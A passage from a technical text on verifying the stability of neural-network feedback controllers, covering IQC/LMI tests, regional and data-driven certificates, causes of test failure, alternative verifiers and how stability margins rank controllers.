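The first controller balances an inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m, using a torque of at most 0.7 Nm. If the pendulum is at rest at an angle θ of more than about 72 degrees from upright, gravity exceeds the largest available torque and the pendulum falls further whatever the network does, so the guarantee has to be regional. Gravity enters the model through sin θ. Yin and colleagues moved the linear part into M and treated the difference θ − sin θ as a block in Delta. For angles up to 0.73 radians (42 degrees), the ratio of this difference to θ lies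 between 0 and 0.087. They treated saturation as another block, with a local sector bound derived from the largest signal the network can produce within the box. They kept all biases at zero during training to keep the equilibrium at zero. The solver found an ellipsoid that satisfies both the limit on the angle and the limits on the neuron inputs.

The second controller is the vehicle-steering network on which Pauli and colleagues later tested their multipliers. The car travels at 28 m/s, and its steering saturates at 30 degrees. The plant's four states are the distance from the lane edge, the heading error and their rates of change. Adding constraints that compare each neuron with itself one step earlier reduced the trace of P from 4.4 to 2.9.

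Yin and colleagues also report that det(P⁻¹) rose from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶, and they describe it as proportional to the volume of the region. But the volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, so the region grew by a factor of about 1.9, not the 3.4 their description implies.

The car also shows how narrow a guarantee can be, because the analysis assumes a straight road. In training, the road curved at random, with curvatures of up to 1/200 per metre. A bend shifts the equilibrium, so the certificate does not cover the car's behaviour in bends.

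### When the weights change

Passing the test at two weight settings does not guarantee stability during the transition between them, as Kretchmar emphasises. One reason is that the weights in between may be unstable. The two settings from the earlier example, which send (p, q) to (2q, 0) and to (0, 2p), are both stable. But halfway between them the loop sends (p, q) to (q, p), so the state (1, 0) alternates with (0, 1) forever.

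Testing every setting along the way would still not guarantee stability under switching, because each test may return a different Lyapunov function. For example, V1 = p² + 5q² proves the first setting stable and V2 = 5p² + q² proves the second. Under the first setting, the state (0, 1) moves to (2, 0), so V1 falls from 5 to 4 but V2 rises from 1 to 20. If the system then switches to the second setting, V2 starts from 20 instead of 1, and repeated switching can make both functions grow without limit.

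A test for changing weights therefore has to find one V that falls for every setting in the permitted range. In the one-neuron loop x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) − v·tanh(w·x(k)), V = x² falls however fast the weights change, provided w stays positive and the product vw stays between 0 and some limit below 1.9. No such V exists for the pair of two-state settings, because switching between them makes the state grow.

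Giving every weight its own range in Delta, as Kretchmar did, makes the test much larger. Without biases, the pendulum controller of Yin and colleagues has 64 neurons and 1,120 weights, so Delta would grow from 64 network blocks to 1,184. A bound on the whole network, such as a Lipschitz constant, avoids this growth as long as the test allows time-varying functions.

The engineer can also limit how often the weights change. The two-state example is harmless if each setting lasts at least two steps, because the state then reaches zero before the next change.

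A regional guarantee may no longer apply after the setting changes, even if both settings have a certified ellipsoid, because the state may be inside the first ellipsoid but outside the second at that moment. Changing a bias can also move the equilibrium, and the centre of the ellipsoid with it. Either the test must find one ellipsoid for the whole range of settings, or the controller must check before each change that the current state is inside the new setting's ellipsoid.

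### Bounds on disturbances

Stability is a weak requirement, since a loop can be stable and still respond badly to disturbances. A bound γ on the energy gain from a disturbance d to an output e covers the same set of loops. Its certificate ensures

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ γ²|d(k)|² − |e(k)|²

When the bounds on the neurons are local, such a guarantee can hold only for sufficiently small disturbances. In the loop with the factor 1.1, a single added disturbance of d = 6 moves the state from rest to 6, and the state never returns, so no finite gain bound holds for that disturbance. But while the state stays between −1 and 1, its multiplier lies between 0.6 and 0.72, and V = 3.56x² satisfies the inequality for e = x and γ = 3.56. Summing the inequality from rest then gives x² ≤ 3.56 × (energy of d) at every step. So if the energy of d is at most 0.28, the state stays in the interval and the gain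 bound holds.

A gain bound limits the total energy of the response, but the response can still have a short, dangerous peak. Bounding the peak requires a second condition, |e|² ≤ σ²V, which limits the size of the output at each moment based on the current value of V.

### Distance from a reference loop

Engineers often train a network to imitate a controller they already trust. Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, bound how far the loop with the network can deviate from the loop with the original controller. Their reference loop consists of a linear model of the plant and the original controller. The actual loop has the same linear part, plus the plant's uncertainty and the network.

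Both loops start from the same known state, so the difference ζ between their states starts at zero. It then changes for two reasons: the plant uncertainty acts on the actual loop, and the two controllers produce different signals. Zenati and Aouf split the difference between the control signals into three parts:

difference = Λζ + (linear part of the training error) + ε

The first part arises because the network sees a slightly different state from the one in the reference loop. By the mean value theorem, its reaction equals ζ times the network's derivatives Λ at some point between the two states. The training error is the difference between the network and the ideal controller when both receive the reference state x̂. Its linear part is known, and an IQC bounds the remainder ε. What is left is a linear system with varying coefficients Λ and bounded uncertainties, and the same kind of inequality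 as for the energy gain yields

size of (y − ŷ) < γ·√(size of d² + size of x̂²)

Here y and ŷ are the outputs of the two loops, and d is the reference signal both must follow. A second theorem bounds the largest deviation at any moment. Zenati and Aouf present this bound as an advantage over a region of attraction because it also covers what happens before the loop settles.

Two steps of the derivation need additional checks. First, Zenati and Aouf assume that |ε| is at most a fixed fraction of the input signals because ε is the remainder of a linear approximation. This bound is only certain near zero, so for larger signals it has to be checked on the actual network. Second, their certificate can also use a matrix P that varies with the intermediate point from the mean value theorem, which requires this point to move smoothly and at a limited speed. The theorem guarantees that such a point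 exists at each moment, but not that it moves smoothly. Using a constant P removes this requirement.

*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati, Aouf and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier version of the method and gives figures for a robot arm with one joint. It measures the deviation as a ratio to the combined outputs of both loops, so its figures are not comparable with those of the 2026 version. The computed bound on this ratio was 0.0567. In two simulations, one with a periodic reference signal and one without, the ratio peaked at about 0.045 and 0.051, so the bound was about 11 per cent above the larger peak.

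The bound implies a deviation of at most 12 per cent of the reference response, and a tighter rearrangement of the same inequality lowers this to 8.4 per cent. Both figures assume that the arm stays within 90 degrees of its rest position, because the bounds on gravity and on the training error hold only there. The calculation does not prove that the arm stays in this range, because it includes no condition like the one that keeps an ellipsoid inside a box.

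### Measured trajectories instead of a model

So far the engineer has had to supply the plant's matrices. An engineer who knows only approximate values can give each entry an interval instead. *Robust Stability of Neural Feedback Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (2025) gives LMI conditions for this case. A plant with two states and one input has six entries and so 64 combinations of extreme values, and the number doubles with each further entry. The paper introduces three relaxed conditions that take less computation and proves that all three are feasible in the same cases.

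In *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, Zhang, Coulson and Xu use measurements instead of a plant model. They assume a linear plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) with unknown A and B, a known network, and a short record of states and control signals. The inequality of Yin and colleagues depends only on the next state the plant produces from a given state and control signal, not on any other property of the plant. If the recorded pairs of state and control signal are linearly independent, and there are as many pairs as state variables and control inputs combined, every possible pair is a linear combination of them. Because the plant is linear, its next state is the same combination of the recorded next states. The measurements can therefore replace A and B in the inequality.

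Without noise, the new inequality is the same size as the old one and is feasible exactly when the old one is, because the data then determine A and B uniquely. The guarantee is as strong as with a perfect model, but the engineer doesn't have to compute one.

Data from the running loop may not meet the independence condition. Suppose the positioning plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) runs with the controller u = −0.1x and produces the states 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Any plant x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) with a − 0.1b = 0.9 would have produced the same record, including one with b = 0, where the control signal has no effect. A network's nonlinearity can keep u from being exactly proportional to x, but near the equilibrium the deviation may be small. Zhang and colleagues note that a separate experiment without the controller can provide suitable data.

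With noise, a whole set of plants is consistent with the record, and the certificate has to hold for all of them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a linearised inverted pendulum with the network from Yin and colleagues' pendulum example, using three time steps of data. Without noise, the certified region had an area of 1.76. When they allowed noise with an energy of up to 5 × 10⁻⁷ in any direction, or a size of about 0.0007, the area shrank by about a fifth, to 1.42. A longer record might narrow down the set of plants, but the theorem covers only records of the minimum length, and Zhang and colleagues leave longer ones to future work.

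A certificate based on measurements still depends on assumptions about the plant. It covers every linear plant that fits the data within the noise bound, but a real pendulum is not linear. It also assumes that the noise in the recorded data is absent when the certified loop runs.

### What no pass covers

The most obvious gap is plant behaviour outside the model. The car's matrices depend on its speed, mass and tyre stiffness, so a certificate computed for 28 m/s does not cover 20 m/s or a wet road unless Delta includes those changes. The test uses only M and the bounds, so it cannot show whether they leave something out.

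The guarantee also depends on the sensors, because Yin and colleagues assume that the network receives the exact state or an exact linear function of it. A sensor error proportional to the signal can go into Delta as another block, but a constant offset cannot, because it acts even when the loop is at rest. If the network in the loop with the factor 1.1 reads x + c instead of x, an offset of c = 1 moves the resting point from 0 to about −1.26. With c above about 3, the resting point disappears and the state diverges even if it starts at zero. If a camera and a second network estimated the state, the engineer would need a proven bound on their error for every scene the system could encounter.

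A certificate also does not show that the loop performs well. In the positioning loop x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) − a·tanh(x(k)), training might produce a = −0.05. Each step then multiplies x by a factor between 0.9 and 0.95, so the loop passes, but near its target it converges more slowly than it would without the network. If the target is wrong, the certificate still guarantees convergence to that target. Similarly, a small deviation from a reference loop is useful only if the reference loop performs well.

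Finally, solvers work with rounded numbers, so the matrices they return satisfy the inequality only approximately. As precautions, Yin and colleagues describe requiring every eigenvalue to be at most −10⁻⁶ instead of merely negative, or solving the problem with "≤ 0" and checking afterwards whether the solution lies on the boundary. Both make an error less likely, but neither proves that the inequality holds. To prove it, the engineer can insert the returned P and λᵢ into the original conditions and check the signs in exact or interval arithmetic. This is much easier than finding the matrices because it involves no optimisation. The check must use the weights as the device stores them, since rounding them to fewer digits creates a different network.

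## What a failed test shows

A test fails when it returns no certificate: the solver reports that the LMI is infeasible, or the upper bound on mu stays at 1 or above. This can happen for five reasons:

1. The loop is unstable.
2. The loop is stable, but another block within the same bounds would destabilise it.
3. Every block within the bounds gives a stable loop, but the family of multipliers is too small to prove it.
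4. The chosen form of Lyapunov function is too simple.
5. A certificate exists, but the solver did not find it.

Any test of this kind will probably fail some stable loops. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, cite the result that deciding stability is NP-hard even if the network has a single neuron. Solving an LMI takes polynomial time, so a test that passed every stable loop would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which is probably impossible.

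The following loop has two neurons and is stable from every starting state:

x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + 0.6·tanh(2x(k)) − 1.2·tanh(x(k))

Each step multiplies the state by a factor between 0.15 and 0.5. But if the analyst describes each neuron only by a gain between 0 and 1, γ1 for the neuron with input x and γ2 for the one with input 2x, the factor becomes 0.5 + 1.2(γ2 − γ1). This can be as large as 1.7, and the loop fails both tests.

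### Checking the loop and the solver

Instability near the equilibrium is the easiest cause to detect. The analyst replaces each activation function by its slope at the equilibrium and computes the eigenvalues. For the one-neuron loop with g = 2, the eigenvalue is −1.1, so the loop is unstable and no better test will certify it. For the two-neuron loop, the calculation gives 0.5, which rules out instability near the equilibrium but not elsewhere.

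Simulation can explore the rest of the state space, but it can only disprove global stability, not prove it. One trajectory that diverges or settles into a cycle is enough to show that the modelled loop is not globally stable, but even a thousand converging trajectories leave other starting states untested. The two-state counterexample to Aizerman's and Kalman's conjectures is stable for every constant gain in its range, yet it has a cycle that only a simulation from a suitable starting state reveals.

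Solver failures can be hard to recognise because the software may report them as infeasibility. Detailleur and colleagues alternate between two optimisation problems to enlarge a certified region. Any solution of the first problem also satisfies the constraints of the second, so the second is always feasible. In the seventh round the solver still reported the second problem as infeasible, which they attribute to the solver's numerical tolerance.

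They could recognise the error because they already had a feasible solution. An analyst without one can create a similar situation by shrinking the network's output weights until the test passes, then increasing them in small steps. If the point of failure moves when the analyst changes the solver's tolerance or the units of the states, the problem is at least partly numerical. Some algorithms also stop early by design. Wang and colleagues limit their search to ten rounds and return "unknown" if it finds nothing, but they warn that "unknown" does not mean the conditions are infeasible.

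### What the lower bound on mu adds

A lower bound on mu above 1 can help explain a failure, because it comes with a destabilising perturbation. For the two-neuron loop, mu is 2.4, and a smallest destabilising perturbation sets the gains to γ1 = 0.29 and γ2 = 0.71. With these gains the factor is exactly 1, so the state never shrinks.

The analyst can now check whether the trained network could produce these gains. In this example it cannot, because the gain of tanh falls as its input grows. The neuron with input 2x therefore always has the smaller gain, but the perturbation needs it to have the larger one. The loop failed the test because the description of the neurons allows gains that the network cannot produce. The perturbation also shows how to improve that description. If the analyst adds the fact that γ2 is never larger than γ1, the factor lies between −0.7 and 0.5, and the loop is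 provably stable from every initial state.

The perturbation may also be one that no activation function can produce. For the lightly damped spring from earlier, x″ + 0.1x′ + (1 + d)x = 0, the smallest complex d that destabilises it has a magnitude of about 0.1 and shifts an oscillation by a quarter of a cycle, so that the extra force cancels the damping. An LTI block with memory could produce this shift, but a fixed function of the position x cannot, because its output rises and falls with x without delay.

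If 1 lies between the lower and upper bounds on mu, the test may have failed only because the D-scaling bound is too loose. When the test uses one constant scaling for all frequencies, failure is conclusive. By Shamma's theorem, if no such scaling exists, some allowed time-varying block destabilises the loop, though the theorem does not construct that block.

### What a dual solution proves

Every LMI has a dual, a second convex problem that is feasible exactly when the LMI is infeasible. A dual solution therefore proves that no certificate exists within the chosen family, so the test did not fail because of a solver error.

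For example, in the unstable loop x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + 0.5·tanh(x(k)), suppose the state is 1 and the neuron's output is 0.2. The next state is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so V does not change, whatever P is. The sector term 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) is positive, so adding it with any weight λ ≥ 0 cannot make the sum negative. A certificate needs a negative sum for every state and output, so this one pair rules out every choice of P and λ. With the actual tanh, the output at a state of 5 is about 1, which is also a fifth of the state, so the loop stays there.

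In general the dual solution is a positive semidefinite matrix H, which can be read as the average of many such pairs. If H has rank one, there is only one pair, and it may describe an actual equilibrium. *On Dual of LMIs for Absolute Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Feedback Systems* (Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to extract a destabilising activation function. Its multipliers compare neurons that share one activation function with slope between 0 and 1. If H has rank one, its entries give a state and one output per neuron. Gyotoku and colleagues prove that some function in the class passes through all these input–output points, and construct one by joining the points with straight lines. The loop with this function has a non-zero equilibrium, so stability does not hold for the whole class.

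The example has two states and four neurons. With the extracted function in place of tanh, the loop returns to zero when started at (−0.5, −0.5), but stays at (0.73, 1.57) when started there. This proves that no test covering the whole class of functions can pass. It does not show what the loop would do with tanh, because the extracted function gives 0 for an input of 0.42, where tanh gives 0.40.

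The two-neuron loop fails in the same way. If its activation is an odd function that is 0 for inputs from 0 to 1 and rises with slope 5/6 after that, then at x = 1 the loop gives 0.5 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 1, so the state stays at 1. The function's slope lies between 0 and 1, so no multiplier that is valid for all odd functions with slopes in that range can certify the loop, not even a dynamic Zames–Falb multiplier. The analyst has to use a property specific to tanh, such as local sector bounds. For states between −1.5 and 1.5, these bounds keep the factor between −0.31 and 0.98, which gives only a regional certificate, although the tanh loop is stable everywhere.

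*Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems* (Gyotoku, Yuno et al., 2025) extends the method to discrete time, where it needs an extra condition. A quadratic V has the same value at x and −x, so a pair of state and output that sends the state to its negative also rules out every certificate without being an equilibrium. The paper's theorem excludes this case by requiring that no entry of the state changes sign. In the one-neuron loop with g = 2, for example, a state of 1 and an output of 0.95 lead to a next state of 0.9 − 1.9 = −1. With tanh, the state alternates between about 0.4 and −0.4.

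Both versions require every neuron to apply the same function and to return 0 for an input of 0, which excludes most networks with biases. The matrix that carries neuron outputs back to neuron inputs must also have a norm below 1. With one hidden layer this matrix is zero, but in deeper networks it contains the weights between layers, and training can easily push its norm above 1. H is also not guaranteed to have rank one. If its rank is higher, the constraints may hold only on average over several pairs, none of which has to be possible. The test could then have failed either because there is a destabilising block that the method did not extract or because the family of multipliers was too small.

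### Multipliers and Lyapunov functions that are too simple

By the KYP lemma, restricting V to quadratic functions makes the test no more conservative once the multipliers are fixed, provided that M is LTI and the constraints hold for all inputs. It therefore makes sense to enlarge the family of multipliers first. In the earlier actuator example, this alone more than doubled the certified error. If the certified limit stops rising and a simulation becomes unstable just above it, there is little room left to raise it.

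The form of V matters more if the plant is nonlinear. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use a well-known system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function at all:

x′ = −x + xy
y′ = −y

Every trajectory converges to zero, because y decays and x then decays too. But x grows while y is above 1. If y starts at 10, x increases about 800-fold before it shrinks, and this factor rises exponentially with the starting value of y. V would have to be larger at the start than when x peaks, and a polynomial does not grow fast enough for that.

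Yarbrough and colleagues therefore represent V by a ReLU network. An early candidate with eight neurons divided the square from −10 to 10 into 16 regions, and the conditions on V failed in ten of them. The system is stable, so these failures rule out only that candidate. Their software uses the violations it finds as training data for the next one.

A regional certificate also depends on the shape of V. A quadratic V can only certify ellipsoids, which fit poorly inside a region of attraction that is curved or has corners.

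### Measured gaps

Measuring conservatism directly means comparing the certified limit with the true one, which is rarely known for a practical loop. Comparisons between tests are easier to find. Wang and colleagues computed upper bounds on the incremental gain, the largest ratio of the difference between two outputs to the difference between the disturbances that caused them. They compared the full LMI, which includes every neuron, with a reduced version and the small-gain test. The table shows the lowest bound they found with each test.

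| Loop | Full LMI | Reduced LMI | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-state plant, 20 layers | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 |
| Five-state plant, 20 layers | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| Spacecraft docking, two hidden layers | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |
| One-state plant, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Five-state plant, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |

In the docking example, a spacecraft approaches another using a conventional controller plus a tanh network with 256 neurons per hidden layer. The thrusters may deliver up to 5 per cent more or less than commanded. The full LMI proves that the true gain is at most 1.15, so the small-gain bound is at least 56 per cent too high. The reduced LMI's bound is 7 per cent above the full LMI's. The comparison includes no simulated gain, so the gap between 1.15 and the true gain is unknown.

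Detailleur and colleagues' example allows a partial comparison between a certified region and a physical limit. One state variable of their plant grows by 5 per cent per step, while the saturated control signal can change it by at most 0.1 per step, so no controller can bring it back from a value of 2 or more. The published coefficients imply that the certified region for their ReLU controller extends to about 1.1 in this variable. Part of the gap may be due to conservatism in the test, but the network may also fail well before the value reaches 2.

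This network was trained to imitate a model predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every step. The certified region is smaller than the set of states for which that problem has a solution, but it includes some states outside that set. The network can therefore work from states where the original controller cannot, so using the controller's operating range to measure the analysis's conservatism would give the wrong answer.

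### Verifiers that describe the network more exactly

Other verification methods replace the sector and slope bounds with a more exact description of the network.

**Mixed-integer programming** gives each ReLU neuron a variable s that is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). If the neuron's input v is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output w satisfies

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w ≤ u·s, w ≤ v − l·(1 − s)

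For s = 1 these inequalities force w = v, and for s = 0 they force w = 0, so the encoding is exact. If the plant and V are also piecewise linear, the solver can search the region for the state where the change in V is largest. If V falls there, it falls everywhere in the region. According to Detailleur and colleagues, mixed-integer methods have also certified networks by comparing them with a robust controller whose stability is already known. In the worst case, the solver must search all on–off patterns. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as limited to relatively shallow, piecewise-linear networks.

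**Sum-of-squares programming** looks for polynomial certificates. A polynomial that is a sum of squares is never negative, and a solver can search for such polynomials with an LMI. Detailleur and colleagues use the three exact ReLU constraints given earlier. The factors multiplying these constraints can be polynomials instead of constants, and V may depend on the neurons' outputs as well as the state, so it can bend where the network does. The plant must be polynomial. Tanh is not an algebraic function, so they propose replacing it with cx/√(1 + (cx)²), which has the same general shape and an exact polynomial description. For an existing tanh network, the analyst must add a bound on the difference between the two functions.

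A regional sum-of-squares test can pass an unstable loop if it checks only that V is nonnegative and decreases within the region. For the unstable loop x(k+1) = 2x(k), Detailleur and colleagues show that V = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5 is never negative and falls at every step from states between −0.5 and 0.5. V falls because it has a local maximum at the equilibrium and the state is moving away from it. The solver must therefore also prove that the state stays in the region, or V must be constructed to have its minimum at the equilibrium.

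**Branch-and-bound** checks a given V on a box of states. The software alpha-beta-CROWN first runs a gradient search for a state that violates the conditions. If it finds none, it computes linear functions of the state that bound the expression from above and below. For example, if a ReLU's input v is between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0.5v and 0.5v + 0.5. If the bounds are too loose, the software splits the box and tries again on each part.

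Splitting helps because many neurons stay on or stay off throughout a smaller box. Suppose two identical ReLU neurons receive the same input, between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The true difference is always 0. Interval bounds allow anything from −1 to 1, and the linear bounds above narrow this to −0.5 to 0.5. After a split at zero, each ReLU is linear on each half, and the linear bounds give 0.

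To obtain a region of attraction in discrete time, Li and colleagues check that for every state x in the box, either V(x) is at least ρ, or the next state is still in the box and V has fallen by at least a fixed fraction. If this holds, all states in the box with V below ρ converge to the equilibrium. In continuous time, the check leaves out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, so it proves only that trajectories reach that neighbourhood.

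Hyperlyve combines splitting with an exact description of V, a ReLU network, by listing all the regions on which V is linear. Apart from the equilibrium, V is positive throughout a region if it is positive at the region's corners. The gradient of V is constant within each region, so branch-and-bound only has to handle the nonlinearity of the closed loop. The method requires smooth dynamics, so it works with a tanh controller but not a ReLU one.

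| Method | Plant | Network | Uncertainty | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQC test | LTI, with other nonlinear terms in Delta | Activations with sector or slope bounds | Parameters, delays, saturation and unmodelled dynamics | No certificate of the chosen form, or a solver failure |
| Mixed-integer programming | Piecewise linear | ReLU and similar | Bounded disturbances with linear limits | A state at which the given V fails, or a timeout |
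| Sum-of-squares | Polynomial | ReLU or algebraic activations | Bounded parameters, as extra variables | No certificate up to the chosen degree, or a solver failure |
| Branch-and-bound | Any combination of supported operations | Most common types | Disturbances bounded at every step | A state at which the given V fails, or a timeout |

The main reason to keep using IQCs is the difference shown in the uncertainty column. A branch-and-bound verifier can treat a disturbance or an unknown mass as another dimension of the box. It can't do this with an unmodelled LTI block known only by its gain, because the block's internal state has unknown dimension. The IQC test covers the block with one inequality, as in the vehicle-steering example.

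### Cost in neurons and states

The LMI gains a row with every neuron, so memory soon limits the size of network the solver can handle. On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, Wang and colleagues could solve the full LMI for a network with 60 layers of 50 neurons each, or 3,000 neurons, but the solver ran out of memory at 80 layers. A method that uses the layered structure to split the matrix into smaller ones gave the same bounds and also failed at 80 layers.

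The size of their reduced LMI depends only on the widths of the last two layers. The multipliers for the earlier layers come from a fast algorithm that estimates Lipschitz constants layer by layer. The solver then optimises the remaining unknowns together with P, and the procedure repeats with updated weights on the network's inputs. Unlike the small-gain test, this method keeps some information about how the plant and the network interact.

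With the reduced LMI, Wang and colleagues certified loops with 5,000 layers, or 250,000 neurons. At this depth, the most accurate Lipschitz algorithm ran out of memory and another took more than an hour, so they used faster, less accurate ones. The networks are synthetic and much deeper than practical controllers. The plants have at most five states, so the results show how the method scales with neurons but not with states.

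Sum-of-squares problems grow much faster. Detailleur and colleagues' example has two states and two hidden layers of five neurons, plus two neurons for saturation. Each of these appears at both the current and the next step, which makes 28 variables. A general polynomial of degree six in 28 variables needs a matrix with 4,495 rows, which is why they used only some of the terms. For the vehicle-steering loop, with four states and 64 neurons, the same calculation gives about 438,000 rows.

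Branch-and-bound, by contrast, is practical for large networks, because computing the bounds once takes about as long as a gradient step in training. A graphics processor can also handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of states. Dividing each axis into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two states, 10,000 for four and ten billion for ten. The software avoids some of this growth by splitting only where the bounds are inconclusive, but Yarbrough and colleagues still describe complete branch-and-bound as often prohibitive for complex systems with many states.

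In their measurements, their method lists the regions of a ReLU network more than 150 times faster than competing tools. They also prove that checking whether a piecewise-linear V is valid is co-NP-complete. A single, quickly checked state is enough to show that V is invalid, but there may be no comparably short proof that V is valid, and the verifier may have to go through every region.

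## What the margin measures and when it misorders controllers

An engineer may want to choose between controllers that pass a test by comparing the numbers it returned. In a footnote to his concluding chapter, Kretchmar writes that the loop is more stable the further mu lies below 1, and more unstable the further it lies above. For his distillation column, he found a mu of 1.2 for weights from an unconstrained training run and 0.22 for the final weights of a run that stayed within tested ranges. The first controller was unstable in simulation, so mu at least put these two in the right order. But an engineer comparing two controllers that both pass has to know what mu measures.

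### The numbers in use

The table gives seven numbers for the one-neuron loop with g = 1, which is x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) − tanh(x(k)).

| Number | Meaning | Unit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/mu | Factor by which the ranges of all δs can grow together before one of them can destabilise the loop | None | 1.2 |
| Largest certified sector | Highest β for which the test passes with neuron gains between 0 and β | Neuron output per neuron input | 1.9 |
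| Disk margin | Size α of the largest tolerated disk of combined gain and phase errors | None | 0.58 (near zero) |
| Certified energy gain | Upper bound on the size of the output divided by the size of the disturbance | Output unit per disturbance unit | 10 |
| Decay rate | Factor that bounds the state's shrinkage in each step | Per step | 0.9 |
| Region volume | Size of the certified set of starting states | Product of the state units | Unlimited |
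| Certificate slack | How far the largest eigenvalue of the certificate matrix lies below zero | Depends on the scale of P and Λ | 0.18 or 178 |

A better controller has a lower energy gain and a lower decay rate, but a higher value of the other numbers.

The first two rows differ, although they describe the same neuron, because they widen its gain range in different ways. A 1/mu of 1.2 corresponds to widening the range about its centre from [0, 1] to [−0.1, 1.1], and the loop fails at the lower end. The largest certified sector keeps the lower end at 0 and raises only the upper end, which can reach 1.9.

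Ranking controllers by region volume does not depend on the units of the states, but ranking them by the trace of P, which Yin and colleagues and Pauli and colleagues minimise, does. Suppose two controllers have certified ellipses with P = diag(1, 4) and P = diag(3, 1). The second has the smaller trace, 4 against 5. If the engineer doubles the unit of the first state, the traces become 8 and 13, and the order reverses. The same change multiplies both areas by the same factor, so their order stays the same. However, area does not measure shape, and the larger ellipse may leave out states that matter in operation.

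### Gain, phase and disk margins

Control engineers used gain and phase margins long before LMI solvers existed. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) defines both by multiplying the loop's response by a factor f, which is 1 if the model is perfect. The gain margin is the range of positive real f for which the loop stays stable, often given in decibels. The phase margin is the largest angle by which f can rotate the signal without destabilizing the loop, usually given in degrees. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) notes that aviation regulators write their robustness requirements in terms of gain and phase margins.

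A real plant differs from its model in gain and phase at once. The disk margin therefore uses a set of complex factors:

f = (1 + ½(1 − σ)δ) / (1 − ½(1 + σ)δ), with δ complex and |δ| < α

For a fixed skew σ, the disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable. With σ = 0 the gain can rise or fall by the same factor, and α = 2/3 allows gains from 0.5 to 2. With σ = −1 the same α allows gains from 0.33 to 1.67. Two disk margins are comparable only if they have the same skew.

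Seiler and colleagues give the example of a third-order plant with a constant controller. The loop tolerates a 3.6-fold increase in gain if the phase is exact, and a phase error of 29.1 degrees if the gain is exact. Its disk margin with σ = 0 is about 0.46, and that disk contains gain factors only up to 1.59 and phase errors only up to 26 degrees.

A network controller makes the loop nonlinear, so f as a function of frequency no longer describes it fully. Junnarkar and colleagues let δ be any block with energy gain below α, including nonlinear and time-varying ones. They describe δ by one quadratic constraint and the neurons by sector bounds, and test both in a single LMI. Bisection then finds the largest certified α, which is a lower bound on the largest α that the loop tolerates. This certified margin covers more perturbations than the classical disk margin, so an engineer should not compare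 it with a classical value computed for an LTI controller.

Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, use two stability margins that can be estimated without a model. They multiply the control signal by a factor, or delay the measurement, and look for the largest factor or delay at which the system remains stable. To test a delay, they reset the system near its equilibrium, run the delayed controller and watch the trajectory. Because the trajectories are finite, the result is an estimate rather than a proof.

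### Slack depends on the scale of the certificate

Certificate slack is the cheapest of these numbers because every solution of the LMI supplies it. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, call it a certificate margin and use it while training a network to steer a small vehicle. Their matrix is the one from the IQC test with a diagonal sector multiplier. Its unknowns P and Λ enter linearly, so multiplying both by t multiplies the whole matrix by t, and the slack with it. For the one-neuron loop with g = 1, the choice P = Λ = 1 gives the matrix

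−0.19,  0.1
0.1,  −1

Its largest eigenvalue is −0.178. With P = Λ = 1,000 it is −178, although the network and the loop are the same.

Vu and colleagues subtract the logarithm of the slack from the training objective. This barrier term rises steeply as the slack approaches zero, which discourages the optimiser from leaving the certified set. Their formulas keep P and Λ above a small positive level but set no upper limit. Once a certified network exists, the optimiser can therefore keep lowering the objective by multiplying P and Λ by a larger and larger factor t, without changing the network, so the objective as stated has no minimum. This means the value of the slack cannot rank two networks. The barrier can still push the weights in a useful direction, because the scaling only adds ln t to ln(slack), and ln t does not depend on the weights.

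Even with the scale of P fixed, the slack can't rank all the networks. With P = 1, the slack in this loop can never exceed 0.19, because V falls by that amount at x = 1 when the neuron's output is zero. A suitable Λ reaches 0.19 for every g between about 0.12 and 1.68, so all these networks have the same maximum slack. Comparing the fall in V with V itself gives the decay rate, which doesn't depend on the scale of P.

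### What ranking by a margin assumes

An engineer who prefers the controller with the larger margin relies on four assumptions:

- The margin refers to the same set of perturbations for every controller.
- The computed bound is equally tight for every controller.
- The perturbations resemble the errors that will occur in operation.
- The engineer judges performance separately.

Two small changes to the one-neuron loop are enough to break them.

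### The same function with different values of mu

Networks with different weights can compute the same control function, and Kretchmar proposed choosing the one with the better stability margin. In a preliminary experiment, he took a network with one tanh neuron, with input weight w and output weight v, and replaced that neuron with two that each had input weight w and output weight v/2. He repeated this with five neurons and with ten. Neither the output function nor mu changed.

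A different split changes mu. Take v = w = 1 and rewrite the neuron as

tanh(x) = (1 + a)·tanh(x) − a·tanh(x)

This is a network with two neurons, and for every a it computes the same function. But the test gives each neuron its own δ:

x(k+1) = 0.4·x(k) − 0.5(1 + a)·δ1·x(k) + 0.5a·δ2·x(k)

In the worst case δ1 and δ2 have opposite signs and their effects add up. The formula for the one-neuron loop then becomes

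peak mu = (0.5 + a) / 0.6

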